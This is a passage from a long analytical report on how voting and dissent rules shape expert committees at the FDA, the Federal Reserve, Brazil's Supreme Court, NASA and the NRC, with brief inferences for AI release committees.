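A change in the drugs is harder to rule out as an explanation. In the sample, committees evaluated 116 new drugs before the voting change and 215 after it, over periods of similar length. If the FDA began referring a different kind of drug, committees might have split more often under any voting rule. The controls cover some differences, such as whether a drug had a special designation, but they can't fully measure how hard a case was.

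Broniatowski and Magee's sample, which ends in 2005, includes meetings with simultaneous voting, so at least one device panel seems to have used it before the FDA asked for it. If Chan and Markou counted such meetings as sequential, the two periods would look more alike than they should, and the true effect would be larger than their estimate. Panels that switched early could also serve as the missing comparison group, though an imperfect one, because panels that chose to switch may have differed from the others.

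The reform also separated voting from explaining the vote, which members used to do together. Urfalino and Costa point out that a spoken vote could give the question a slightly different meaning. A member with doubts might once have said "yes, provided the label carries a warning", but now she must press yes or no before she can mention the label. This may account for some of the extra no votes. Even so, the new procedure very probably reduced unanimity. The fall is large in two overlapping sets of votes, and it also appears in the narrow three-year comparison.

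### Did the advice get better?

More dissent is useful only if it improves decisions. Chan and Markou followed new drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. Some later left the market because of safety or efficacy problems. Others received a *boxed warning*, the FDA's most serious label warning, which suggests that the committee had missed a risk. The table shows the counts for both outcomes.

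| | Sequential voting | Simultaneous voting |
|---|---|---|
| Committee recommended approval | 78 of 116 (67%) | 155 of 215 (72%) |
| FDA approved the recommended drug | 70 of 78 (90%) | 145 of 155 (94%) |
| Approved drug later left the market | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Approved drug had a boxed warning from the start | 27 of 70 (39%) | 77 of 145 (53%) |
| Drug without a boxed warning later received one | 14 of 43 (33%) | 6 of 68 (9%) |
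| Drug with a boxed warning later received a stronger one | 6 of 27 (22%) | 14 of 77 (18%) |

The committees achieved this without rejecting more drugs. Approval rates rose slightly, though the increases could easily be chance. Nobody can say whether the committees also wrongly rejected fewer good drugs, since a rejected drug rarely reaches the market.

Goizueta Business School's article quotes Chan as saying that decisions made by simultaneous voting are "more than twice as effective", based on the fall in withdrawals from 8.6% to 3.4%. That claim is too strong because only 11 drugs were withdrawn. Even if the voting rule had made no difference, there would be about a one in ten chance that six or more of them came from the earlier group, when members voted in turn.

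The later drugs had also been on sale for less time, which left fewer years for rare side effects to appear, so we would expect part of their lower failure rate anyway. Chan and Markou correct for this with a survival analysis, which compares drugs' risk of a bad outcome after the same time on sale. Only the fall in new boxed warnings is statistically significant. The analysis also estimates a lower risk of withdrawal, but this could be chance. It estimates a higher risk of stronger warnings, but the margin of error is too wide to draw a conclusion.

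Even for boxed warnings, the estimates differ: the survival analysis puts the risk 94% lower under simultaneous voting, while the raw figures in the table imply a 73% drop. The analysis adjusts for more than a dozen meeting characteristics using only 20 later warnings, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its estimated size.

The table's totals suggest another way to read the result. Of the drugs from the sequential period, 41 of 70 (59%) had a boxed warning either at approval or later, compared with 83 of 145 (57%) from the simultaneous period. About the same share ended up with a warning, but the later drugs mostly had it from the first day, which is a real benefit to patients. The counts can't show whether this happened because committees spotted risks sooner. The FDA writes the final label, and after Vioxx it had good reason to warn early however its advisers voted.

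Newham and Midjord's simulations give some independent support, since in their model simultaneous voting makes a committee more likely to judge a drug correctly. The advantage is largest when members have poor information or naively assume that everyone before them voted on private evidence. But this result comes from a model that assumes the voting rule doesn't change the evidence members bring to the vote. The case that simultaneous voting improves drug decisions is promising but much weaker than the case that it reduces unanimous votes.

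### Votes stayed public

The FDA never seriously considered a secret ballot, according to Urfalino and Costa. The agency dismissed the idea in one sentence of its guidance, on the grounds that people should be able to understand each expert's opinion and know whose it is. Urfalino and Costa found no one arguing for secrecy, even among the agency's critics.

A secret ballot protects a voter from someone who could punish her for her vote, such as a company that might drop a doctor from its next clinical trial. It doesn't change the incentive of a doctor who owns shares in the company, because she gains from a yes vote whether or not anyone knows she cast it. Urfalino and Costa argue that the FDA and its critics were mostly worried about members who shared a company's interests in this way, and an open vote at least lets the public look for a pattern. Secrecy would also often have failed, because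 a unanimous ballot reveals how everybody voted, and 17 of the 38 votes they studied from 2005 to 2007 were unanimous.

The reform therefore left in place much of what discourages dissent. A member who votes no still has to say so into a microphone a few minutes later, in front of the company, patients and the press. But she now votes without knowing whether she'll be alone, whereas under the old rule the last member to vote could have already heard a dozen colleagues say yes.

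Voting no also takes about as much work as voting yes, with no extra paperwork, because members on both sides state their votes and can explain them. The reviewers of the benefit letter would gain less from voting simultaneously, because they would still have to write a memo to object.

Unlike the members of a release committee at an AI company, FDA advisers have other jobs, and the agency doesn't control their careers. Chan and Markou suggest that simultaneous voting might be worth more in a permanent committee inside an organisation, because people there have more to lose by speaking up. It might also be worth less, since an employee who expects her managers to read her vote has a reason to go along even if she votes without seeing anyone else's. Both are inferences, and the FDA's experience isn't enough to determine which is right.

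### Votes at the FDA up to 2026

By 2024 the FDA was debating whether its advisers should vote at all. It was already consulting them less often. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* reports that the agency referred 55% of the drugs it approved to a committee in 2010 and 6% in 2021.

The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab made the votes more contentious. The FDA approved it in 2021 despite clear opposition from its advisers, three of whom resigned. In an article on the case, Goizueta Business School asks whether a better process could have led to the right decision. But the committee was already voting simultaneously and had given the right warning, so any failure came after the vote.

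Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?* reported that Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, wanted to move away from what he called "gladiator votes", which reduce a meeting to a yes or no on a single question. He preferred to draw advice from the discussion. Votes also confused people about who made the decision, since many assumed that the agency had to follow them. In Pink Sheet's *Adcomm Reform*, Peter Stein, another FDA official, said that the agency's review divisions had themselves argued for discussion-only meetings.

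The advisers disagreed. In a survey of 400 current and former members, 95% said the FDA should keep voting questions, according to BioPharma Dive. The Federation of American Scientists interviewed 30 members in 2024, and 87% of them gave voting the highest score for importance. The federation recommended that the FDA keep votes, define when committees should hold them and end sequential voting.

The studies of the 2007 change give the advisers' side some support. Without a vote, FDA staff have to infer a committee's view from its discussion. Quiet members then have little influence, and early speakers may steer the others. A vote at least requires every member to take a position.

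Under the next administration, the FDA came close to abandoning advisory committee reviews of individual drugs. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, who ran its drug centre, said that the agency "would like to get away" from having panels examine and vote on individual drugs, because he didn't think this was needed (KFF Health News, *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*). PharmTech, a trade magazine, counted only seven committee meetings since the administration took office. *The FDA's emerging aversion to advisory committees* (Fattorini, 2025) reports that Tidmarsh later walked back his statement.

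By the summer of 2026, FDA advisory committees were voting on specific products again, and not all of the votes were one-sided. In June a committee unanimously backed Moderna's flu vaccine, which the FDA had declined earlier in the year to review (Alvarado (2026), *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In July advisers narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides despite thin evidence that they were safe or worked (Fidler (2026), *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). A week later another panel voted 9–3 that Capricor had not shown substantial evidence that its cell therapy works for heart disease in people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy (Fidler (2026), *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). The next day, *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel* (Gardner (2026)) reported a vote in favour of a melanoma drug that the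 agency had twice rejected and that its own scientists still doubted.

In September 2026 the FDA (2026) called its advisory committees a cornerstone of its work and began a nationwide search for new voting members. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner who announced the search, resigned effective December 4. In *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, Bascom and Cooper (2026) report that Sara Brenner is taking over, which makes her the third person to lead the agency since May.

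## The Federal Reserve and Brazil's Supreme Court: publishing debate and counting silence

The FDA changed how its advisers voted but left their votes public. In the 1990s, by contrast, the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, kept its way of voting on interest rates but agreed to publish what its policymakers had said to each other before they voted.

### Speaking against the chair, then voting with him

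The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, meets about eight times a year. When full, its 19 members are the seven governors based in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional Reserve Banks. All of them speak, but only the governors, the New York president and four of the other presidents, in rotation, can vote. Under Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee from 1987 to 2006, members first gave their views of the economy, mostly from prepared remarks. Greenspan then proposed an interest rate, the others responded, and the committee voted.

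The transcripts show many disagreements that never became dissents. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, coded how each member responded to Greenspan's proposals from 1989 to 1997. Members with a vote disagreed aloud with his proposed interest rate 11.8% of the time, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. (The article originally gave 28%, which Meade later corrected to 11.8%.) Members without a vote disagreed aloud 19.3% of the time. They may have spoken more freely because they didn't have to follow their objection with a dissent. But the members without a vote were all regional presidents, who disagreed with the chair more often than governors did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voting.

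Meade suggests that members mentioned small disagreements and saved dissents for large ones. Speaking up without dissenting might still influence the next decision. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, never dissented. He wrote that he listened closely to the discussion because "it could change my mind, even if it could not change my vote", and that he often meant his own remarks to prepare colleagues for the next meeting.

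A dissent probably does little to change the decision at hand. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas at Austin, 2025) reports that the chair's preferred change in interest rates passes almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect. However, Riboni and Ruge-Murcia argue in *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair* that the chair's proposals always pass because the chair designs them to. Alan Blinder, a former governor, also thought the wish to look united sometimes forced even a dominant chair to move towards wavering members. If so, some of the committee's agreement comes from bargaining, as it does on the appeals courts.

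### Why publication could help or hurt

Federal Reserve staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members thought the staff then erased the tapes and no full record survived. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Greenspan revealed that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The committee soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later agreed to publish all future ones after a five-year delay. Because the news surprised nearly everyone, researchers can compare what members said when they thought their words were private with what they said afterwards.

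Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", because members would stop trying out half-formed ideas. But publication could also improve the discussion, because a member has more reason to study the data before a meeting if people outside the committee will read her remarks.

The pressure to agree arises because disagreement makes both members look less competent. Suppose each of two members has an even chance of being an expert, who always reads the economy correctly. A member who isn't an expert guesses and is right half the time. If an outsider hears the two agree, he should put the chance that each is an expert at 60%, even if he doesn't know whether they are right. If he hears them disagree, he should put it at 33%, because two experts would never disagree. This example simplifies the model in Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), *Transparency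 and Pre-meetings*.

By the time the transcripts come out, readers also know how the economy turned out. In the example, a member who proved right has a 67% chance of being an expert, and one who proved wrong has none, whatever her colleague said. This rewards preparation. But real experts sometimes miss the same surprise, so a shared mistake harms a member's reputation less than one she made alone. A member who doubts her own judgement is therefore safer agreeing with the others, while one who is sure of it may want to stand out. Publication can encourage either conformity or dissent, and it should most affect members whose reputations are not yet settled.

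### Members voiced less disagreement after 1993

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) used Meade's coding to compare meetings before and after the discovery. Members became less likely to disagree aloud with Greenspan's proposals, even after controls for the state of the economy and the staff's inflation forecasts. Swank and colleagues give the counts for voting members in the four years on either side of 1993, with 32 meetings in each period.

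| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated views on the proposed interest rate | 325 | 320 |
| Disagreed aloud with the proposal | 48 | 27 |
| Disagreed aloud but voted for the proposal | 27 | 16 |
| Formal dissents | 35 | 13 |
| Governors who disagreed aloud | 17 | 5 |
| Governors' formal dissents | 16 | 2 |

Voiced disagreement fell from 14.8% of stated views in the first period to 8.4% in the second. Members who disagreed aloud went on to dissent at about the same rate in both periods, 21 of 48 (44%) in the first and 11 of 27 (41%) in the second.

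The formal dissents cast doubt on the idea that publication caused the change. The committee published its votes both before and after 1993, so releasing the transcripts should have had little effect on formal dissents, and Meade and Stasavage report no effect in their statistical model. Yet the raw number of formal dissents fell by 63%, more than the 44% fall in voiced disagreement. Something else must have made members dissent less, and it could easily have made them voice less disagreement too.

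One possibility is that the members changed. Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, point out that new arrivals made the committee more moderate and that Greenspan may have sought more agreement. They add that disagreement was already low and fell only slightly.

Swank and colleagues think the real debate moved to private conversations before the meeting, as Greenspan had predicted in 1993. Meyer later said the chair visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. The chair later replaced these visits with a meeting of the governors the day before, which Meyer found "a much truer give-and-take" than the official one. The regional presidents did not attend these discussions. This fits the table, in which voiced disagreement fell by 71% among governors and 29% among presidents (from 31 to 22).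 But new governors with more moderate views could have produced the same pattern, and Meyer joined too late to say whether the private talks had started before 1993.

The decisions don't seem to have become easier. Swank and colleagues count eight meetings in the later period at which the committee departed from the leaning it adopted at the previous meeting, compared with five in the earlier period.

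*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) covers a much longer period, with 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Members' spoken recommendations differed from the final decision 22% of the time, while 7% of formal votes were dissents. After 1993, disagreement with the chair fell by about 10 percentage points among governors, from 29%, and by about 4 points among presidents. Private meetings could again explain the larger drop among governors, as could a change in who the governors were.

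### Newcomers prepared more and conformed more

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, accounted for turnover by comparing what the 19 members who were serving when the news broke said from 1989 to 1993 with what they said from then until 1997. In the discussion of interest rates, the average member used 30% more words after the change and 45% more numbers, but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members seem to have read out longer, more technical speeches and debated each other less. Part of the drop in statements may be due to the light editing of transcripts that the Federal Reserve began after 1993, which may have removed short interruptions.

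Hansen and colleagues also estimated how likely each member was to disagree with Greenspan. They used Meade's coding to identify the topics members tended to raise when they disagreed, then looked for those topics in each member's remarks. By this measure, average disagreement among the 19 did not change detectably. The measure is indirect, but the result suggests that new members account for some of the fall in the table above.

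An average can hide opposite changes, so the researchers compared newcomers to the Federal Reserve system with veterans at the same meetings. This removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone equally, such as a recession. If publication works through reputation, newcomers should have changed more. The table shows how much more a newcomer changed than a colleague with 20 more years in the system, as a percentage of the average before 1993.

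| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | 48% more | 78% more |
| Time on data topics | 24% more | no clear difference |
| Separate statements | no clear difference | 34% fewer |
| Questions | no clear difference | 52% fewer |
| Estimated chance of not disagreeing | not measured | 3.5% higher |

Newcomers brought more data to the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare for weeks, and covered topics that their colleagues did not. When the committee discussed interest rates and they had to react to Greenspan's proposal, they asked fewer questions, covered fewer topics and sounded more like everyone else. Lawrence Roos, once president of the St. Louis Reserve Bank, had described the same caution years earlier, saying that "a young, career-oriented President who's got a family to feed" tends to oppose the governors more moderately.

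The evidence that newcomers disagreed less is weaker than the evidence that they took less part in the exchange. A 3.5% rise is only about three percentage points, and it is based on the topics members raised. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade's direct coding of who disagreed, the result was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

Part of the evidence of better preparation is also weak. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis on the earlier meetings as if the change had happened in October 1990. Newcomers' use of numbers in the discussion of the economy rose by a similar amount around that false date, though the estimate was too noisy to be significant. Their time on data topics did not rise then, so it is the more convincing sign of extra preparation.

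Hansen and colleagues then asked which effect mattered more. They gave a member a high influence score if the topics she raised later came up in her colleagues' remarks. Newcomers' average influence within a meeting rose by 2% to 7% relative to veterans, depending on the measure, and their influence on the next meeting also rose. The researchers conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. That conclusion is reasonable, but newcomers would also score higher if they had become better at guessing what Greenspan would talk about next.

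### Did publication make the decisions worse?

Gardner and Woolley looked for a decline in the quality of the debate. In every transcript from 1978 to 2007, they counted the sentences containing words and phrases that people use when they give reasons. The share of such sentences rose from 14.3% before publication to 18.6% after. But the rise began when Greenspan became chair in 1987, six years before anyone knew about the transcripts. When they controlled for the chair and other factors, publication had no significant effect.

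This counts against Greenspan's fear that publication would make meetings nearly useless. It is less informative about dissent, because the word count does not distinguish a well-argued speech for the chair's proposal from a well-argued objection. Members could have given just as many reasons while disagreeing less.

Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate whether publication made members' recommendations more often right. In their model, each member has imperfect information about the economy and also leans towards higher or lower rates. A member who wants to look competent and unbiased will hide her leaning if outsiders can read her recommendation. After 1993 the governors, who usually favoured lower rates than the presidents, moved towards higher ones, and the presidents moved towards lower ones. The researchers estimate that publication made correct recommendations more likely overall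 and in recessions, but less likely in booms.

On this account, losing some of the disagreement did no harm. If a president always wants higher rates, her colleagues learn little about this month's economy from her objection. The estimate depends heavily on the model, though, because nobody observed which recommendation was right, and the researchers had to infer it from the pattern of recommendations.

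Publication also seems to have made presidents pay more attention to people in their own regions. Once their remarks were due to become public, presidents argued for lower rates when regional unemployment was high compared with the national rate. Before 1993, this link was too weak to detect. A member may speak with an outside audience in mind without becoming more independent, as with the judges whose colleagues accuse them of writing for Twitter.

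### Publishing the debate, the vote or the reasons

An organisation can publish what members say in the meeting, how they vote or their written reasons. A published debate exposes a member's first thoughts, including questions she asked because she didn't understand something. Greenspan's warning about half-formed ideas applies mainly to this option. A published vote shows that a member objected but not why. Written reasons take work, but they let readers judge the objection on its merits and let the member correct her mistakes before anyone sees them.

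The delay before publication also matters. The FOMC announces its votes straight after a meeting but holds the transcripts back for five years, by which time many members have left. Gardner and Woolley think the delay was long enough to protect the discussion. The Bank of England chose an eight-year delay when it decided to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings.

Publishing votes immediately can discourage dissent. *The effect of FOMC votes on financial markets* (Madeira and Madeira, 2018) finds that since the FOMC began to list votes in its press statements, stock prices have risen after unanimous decisions and fallen after decisions with a dissent. Most dissenters wanted higher interest rates, so investors may have reacted to the prospect of higher rates rather than the division itself. Either way, a member who expects her dissent to unsettle markets has another reason to keep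 quiet.

Public votes don't necessarily stop people from dissenting. Calomiris (2020) reports that Federal Reserve governors dissented 208 times between 1957 and 2013, but only four of those dissents came after 1993. Their rate fell from about 5.5 dissents a year to one every five years, while the rate for regional presidents fell from about 4.6 a year to 3.6. Votes were public before and after 1993, so their publicity can't explain why governors almost stopped dissenting and presidents did not. Calomiris thinks that members settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting.

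In December 2025 three of the Federal Reserve's 12 voters dissented from a cut in interest rates, two because they wanted no cut and one because he wanted a larger one. *New Era of Fed FOMC Dissent Expected* (2026), a January forecast from the bank MUFG, predicted a lasting rise from the very low dissent rates of the previous 30 years. It expected the size of the rise to depend on who succeeded Jerome Powell as chair and how political interest-rate decisions became. Members can evidently dissent in public when they disagree strongly enough or gain enough from being seen to dissent, but we can't tell from a few meetings which reason applied.

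This suggests that an AI release committee should publish its votes and considered reasons but keep its discussion private, at least for some years. This inference comes from a committee of prominent economists with secure terms, and the Federal Reserve has never tested the effects of publishing votes, reasons and discussion separately.

### When silence counts as a vote

The FOMC's rules govern what outsiders learn about the members who speak, but a committee's rules can also determine how it records those who say nothing. Brazil's Supreme Court, which has 11 justices, decides many cases in online sessions. The *reporting justice*, who is in charge of the case, posts a proposed decision, and the others have a few days to respond. The court used to count a justice who did not respond in time as having voted with the reporting justice, a practice it reportedly ended in 2020.

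When a court counts silence as agreement, agreeing takes no time. Suppose that agreeing would otherwise take a minute and dissenting takes three hours of writing. Dissenting now takes three hours longer than agreeing, instead of two hours and 59 minutes. That changes almost nothing for a justice who has read the case and thinks the proposal is wrong. It makes a much bigger difference for a justice who hasn't opened the file, because she no longer has to do anything to be counted as agreeing, and the court counts her agreement even though she has formed no view.

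Suppose the reporting justice and three others vote for a proposal, one justice dissents and six do nothing. If silence counts as agreement, the result is ten to one. If the court records the six as not voting, it is four to one. The justices acted the same way in both cases, but the first record makes the court look nearly unanimous. The six may have agreed, run out of time, or disagreed but not wanted to spend three hours writing reasons.

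Ending the default would therefore change the dissent rate even if nobody became more willing to dissent. In the example, dissents rise from one in 11 recorded votes (9%) to one in five (20%). A fair comparison would use dissents per case, which might not rise, because writing a dissent would still take as long.

Researchers sometimes treat silence as agreement too. When an FOMC member said almost nothing about interest rates, Hansen and colleagues assigned her the same mix of topics as Greenspan, but only after reading the short statements and finding that nearly all of them supported his proposal. When a voting rule counts silence as agreement by default, nobody checks whether the silent members agree.

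The same reasoning should apply to AI review, though this is an inference. If an agency sends out an AI-drafted letter unless a reviewer objects within two days, it will record reviewers who were on holiday as having approved. If the agency instead holds the letter until two reviewers approve it, silence delays the letter, and the agency can tell who has responded. Even then, reviewers can approve the letter without reading it, and they still have to write a memo to object.

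## NASA and the US nuclear regulator: formal channels for disagreement

NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, have tried to ensure that objections reach decision-makers by giving employees a written procedure for disagreeing. NASA adopted its procedure after losing two space shuttles and their crews. Before both accidents, engineers had serious doubts, which the managers in charge either never heard or heard only in part.

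### Having to prove that a flight is unsafe

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by telephone not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would make the rubber O-rings in the rockets' joints too stiff to seal in time. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F, while the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F.

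The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident took testimony on what happened next. One NASA official said he was "appalled" by the advice but wouldn't launch against it. Thiokol's team then left the call for half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went on arguing with photographs and a sketch until they felt nobody was listening. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, reversed the advice without polling the engineers. Challenger broke apart about a minute after launch, killing all seven people on board.

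Lund testified that in earlier reviews he had always had to defend the claim that the rockets were ready, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Boisjoly couldn't put a number on the danger because he still lacked the test data he had been trying to get since October. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that proof was impossible. Five of the seals held even on the flight that killed the crew, so a "proof" that all of them would fail would have been wrong.

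When the evidence is inconclusive, the side that has to prove its case loses. Suppose engineers can only say that the chance of disaster is between 1% and 30%. On that evidence, managers will delay if they require proof of safety before launching, but launch if they require proof of danger before delaying. Which rule is better depends on how bad each mistake would be. If a delay would remove the danger, and a disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as a delay, then delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 0.1%, so requiring near-certainty of disaster sets the threshold almost 1,000 times too high.

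This burden of proof falls only on the dissenter, as does the memo that a reviewer must write to stop the benefit letter. The burden of proof is harder to overcome because a reviewer with enough time can always write a memo, while Boisjoly had no way to get his data overnight. This suggests that a release committee will approve more AI models if it asks its safety staff to show that a new model is dangerous than if it asks the developers to show that it is safe, even if the tests are the same.

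The officials who gave the final approval for Challenger didn't know that Thiokol had first advised against launching, or that its engineers still objected. A NASA manager on the call had decided not to tell his superiors. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched had they known all the facts. This is a good argument for giving engineers a way around their immediate managers. But Boisjoly, one of the engineers, believed that managers had the right to overrule him, and he saw no point in doing more after he had made his case, so he might not have used another route even if he'd had one.

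#### Columbia and the "mandatory need"

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers assessing the damage wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the military had begun to prepare after an earlier, informal request, but NASA cancelled it within 90 minutes. Managers wanted to know who had a "requirement" for the pictures, and the engineers learned that they would have to show a "mandatory need". They couldn't, because they needed the pictures to find out how bad the damage was. The board found that the engineers once again had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. Hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and the crew of seven died.

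Rodney Rocha, a leader of the engineering team, wrote an email calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he didn't want to jump the chain of command. Other engineers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that they had expected ridicule from peers and managers if they spoke up. NASA had assured the board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the board concluded that this did not reflect reality. Safety staff attended the meetings but challenged little, and their offices still relied on funding from the programs they were supposed to check.

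The cost of dissent explains only part of what went wrong. Rocha had sent the team's request through his own engineering managers instead of the mission's chain of command, so shuttle managers took it as a preference rather than a need. When the earlier request was cancelled, the engineers mistakenly thought this was the answer to theirs. They also discounted a computer model that had predicted deeper damage, and told managers that their analysis showed no danger to the flight. The managers therefore heard a much weaker objection than the one in Rocha's unsent email.

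### How the procedures work

Under NASA's governance directive (2023), someone asked to go along with a decision can agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a *Formal Dissent*. She must ask for a Formal Dissent by name. She and the person she disagrees with then write down the facts they both accept, and each adds a position, reasons and a recommendation. They present this jointly to the next level of management. If she is unhappy with the result, she can appeal one level at a time, as far as the head of NASA. A manager who rejects the dissent while she can still appeal must explain why to her and to those higher up. The directive also promises "no suppression or retribution".

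NASA's formal channel for disagreement accepts objections on broad grounds. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) describes an earlier version that covered objections concerning safety, mission success, a single project or the agency as a whole.

NASA also changed the position of its safety specialists. It appoints and funds its *Technical Authorities*, who oversee engineering, safety and health, separately from the programs they check. A program that wants to accept a safety risk needs their formal agreement, and the people who will bear the risk, or their representative, must agree too. This rule puts the burden of proof back on those who want to fly, because a program can no longer treat a safety officer's silence as agreement, as it could in 2003.

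The NRC's directives from the mid-2010s set out two procedures for disagreement. In a *non-concurrence*, an employee declines to endorse a document she helped write or review and gives her reasons on a form. The form goes with the document to the official who will sign it, which prevents a repeat of what happened at NASA in 1986, when leaders were unaware of an objection. A *differing professional opinion* challenges a position the agency has already taken. Three people review the challenge, one of them chosen from names the objector suggests.

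| | NASA Formal Dissent | NRC non-concurrence | NRC differing professional opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone on the team who disagrees with a decision | Employees involved in the document | Employees and contractors |
| When | Before or after the decision | Before the document is final | After the agency has taken a position |
| Who answers | The next level of management | The manager responsible for the document | A senior manager, advised by the panel |
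| Where it can go next | Up to the head of NASA | A differing professional opinion | Usually the NRC's executive director for operations |

NASA requires a joint statement, so the person defending the decision shares the writing with the dissenter. The reviewer who objects to the benefit letter, by contrast, writes her memo alone. But NASA's approach may strain relations between colleagues more, because the dissenting engineer has to sit down with the colleague she has just given extra work.

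A Formal Dissent must also rest on "a clear and sound rationale". Boisjoly's photographs of soot from an earlier cold launch would probably have qualified, but his managers had already found them unconvincing. NASA's older *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* warned employees that such a dissent "is a big deal". The warning may keep trivial complaints away from managers, but it also makes starting a dissent more daunting. The training slides in NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) are more encouraging and describe raising substantive dissent as everyone's responsibility.

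### Do people use the channels, and do decisions change?

A written procedure shows only that a channel exists. Counting the dissents people file would show how much they use it but, like a court's dissent rate, would leave out the disagreements they kept to themselves. It would also leave out staff who disagreed but supported the decision, which is the second choice NASA allows. An agency could learn more from an anonymous survey that asked staff how often they had disagreed with a safety decision and what they did about it.

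There is little evidence that formal dissent channels change decisions. *Stifling Dissent*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), compared the channels of US agencies and found few public cases in which using one had led to a change or a serious rethink. Some channels only make sure that leaders hear about a disagreement. Others investigate it and reach a conclusion, and POGO found these mostly in agencies whose disputes are technical. These public cases may understate what the channels achieve, since outsiders are unlikely to find out when a manager quietly corrects a draft after an objection.

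An NRC case shows that a channel can work as designed without changing the decision. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed a differing professional opinion about newly studied earthquake faults nearby. He argued that the plant should not run until its owner had shown that key equipment met the terms of its license. The NRC decided against him, and in 2014 its executive director rejected his appeal. Peck got a hearing, a written answer and a second decision, none of which Boisjoly had. Whether he should have won depends on the earthquake evidence, so the outcome alone can't show whether the NRC listened properly.

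#### The Starliner test flight

NASA's arrangements faced a severe test in 2024. Boeing's Starliner spacecraft carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in June, and five of its thrusters failed as it approached. The crew docked safely, but NASA and Boeing spent the summer arguing about whether the astronauts should return in Starliner. NASA released a 312-page investigation in February 2026. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), the investigators drew on 66 interviews for their account of how people made decisions.

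Some of those interviewed felt that NASA had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove that it was safe. The Challenger and Columbia engineers had made the same complaint 38 and 21 years earlier. A long extract in Roberto's *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (2026) describes leaders who seemed to have made up their minds before hearing everyone. One interviewee recalled people saying, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." The investigators concluded that this created "organizational silence". Participating also took a lot of time, because the meetings had no published agenda and people went to all of them in case one was decisive.

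Some groups did speak up. The Technical Authorities and others at NASA felt that program leaders undervalued or ignored them, and it took what the investigators call "governance intervention" to get more data analyzed before the final decision. NASA then brought Starliner back empty in September. A thruster in the crew module failed during the descent, and losing the one remaining backup would have killed anyone aboard. The astronauts returned on a SpaceX craft the following March.

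So the doubters got more analysis and eventually the safer decision. Having separately funded specialists probably helped, since in 2003 the safety staff had deferred to the program. But the passage doesn't mention a Formal Dissent, so it is weak evidence for that procedure. The interviews also took place after everyone knew how the flight had ended, which may have made the early warnings seem clearer than they were.

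One official, quoted by the Reuters reporter Roulette, said, "There wasn't a clear path for conflict resolution between the teams." NASA had a formal path, but it runs up through NASA's own management, and Boeing's managers report to Boeing. The agency's outside safety panel offered another explanation. The panel thought it would have been much clearer who was responsible for the decision if NASA had classified the flight as a mishap or a close call while it was under way. By inference, an AI developer that brings in outside evaluators could face a similar problem if its dissent procedure covers only its own employees.

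Isaacman (2026), NASA's administrator, blamed leadership more than hardware in *Message from Jared Isaacman*. He told staff that concern for the Starliner program's reputation had influenced the decision not to declare a mishap, and that the program had at first investigated itself. A week later he replaced the heads of the program and of the directorate above it, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced*. The replacements may do more than another promise of "no retribution" to change how managers treat objections, because managers now have something to lose too, but it is too early to tell.

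The channel is also limited because it ends with the head of the agency and can't do much about decisions that come from above him. In July 2025 more than 280 current and former NASA employees sent the agency's interim head a letter of formal dissent against cuts and other changes that they said the White House had dictated. According to the aviation magazine FLYING, the administration dismissed the dissenters.

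### Assigning someone to object

An organisation can avoid relying on volunteers to dissent by appointing a *devil's advocate*, a member whose job is to argue against the group's view whatever she thinks of it. Colleagues have little reason to resent her for doing what they asked, so the role removes most of the strain that dissent puts on her relations with them. She also doesn't have to decide whether an objection is worth the trouble.

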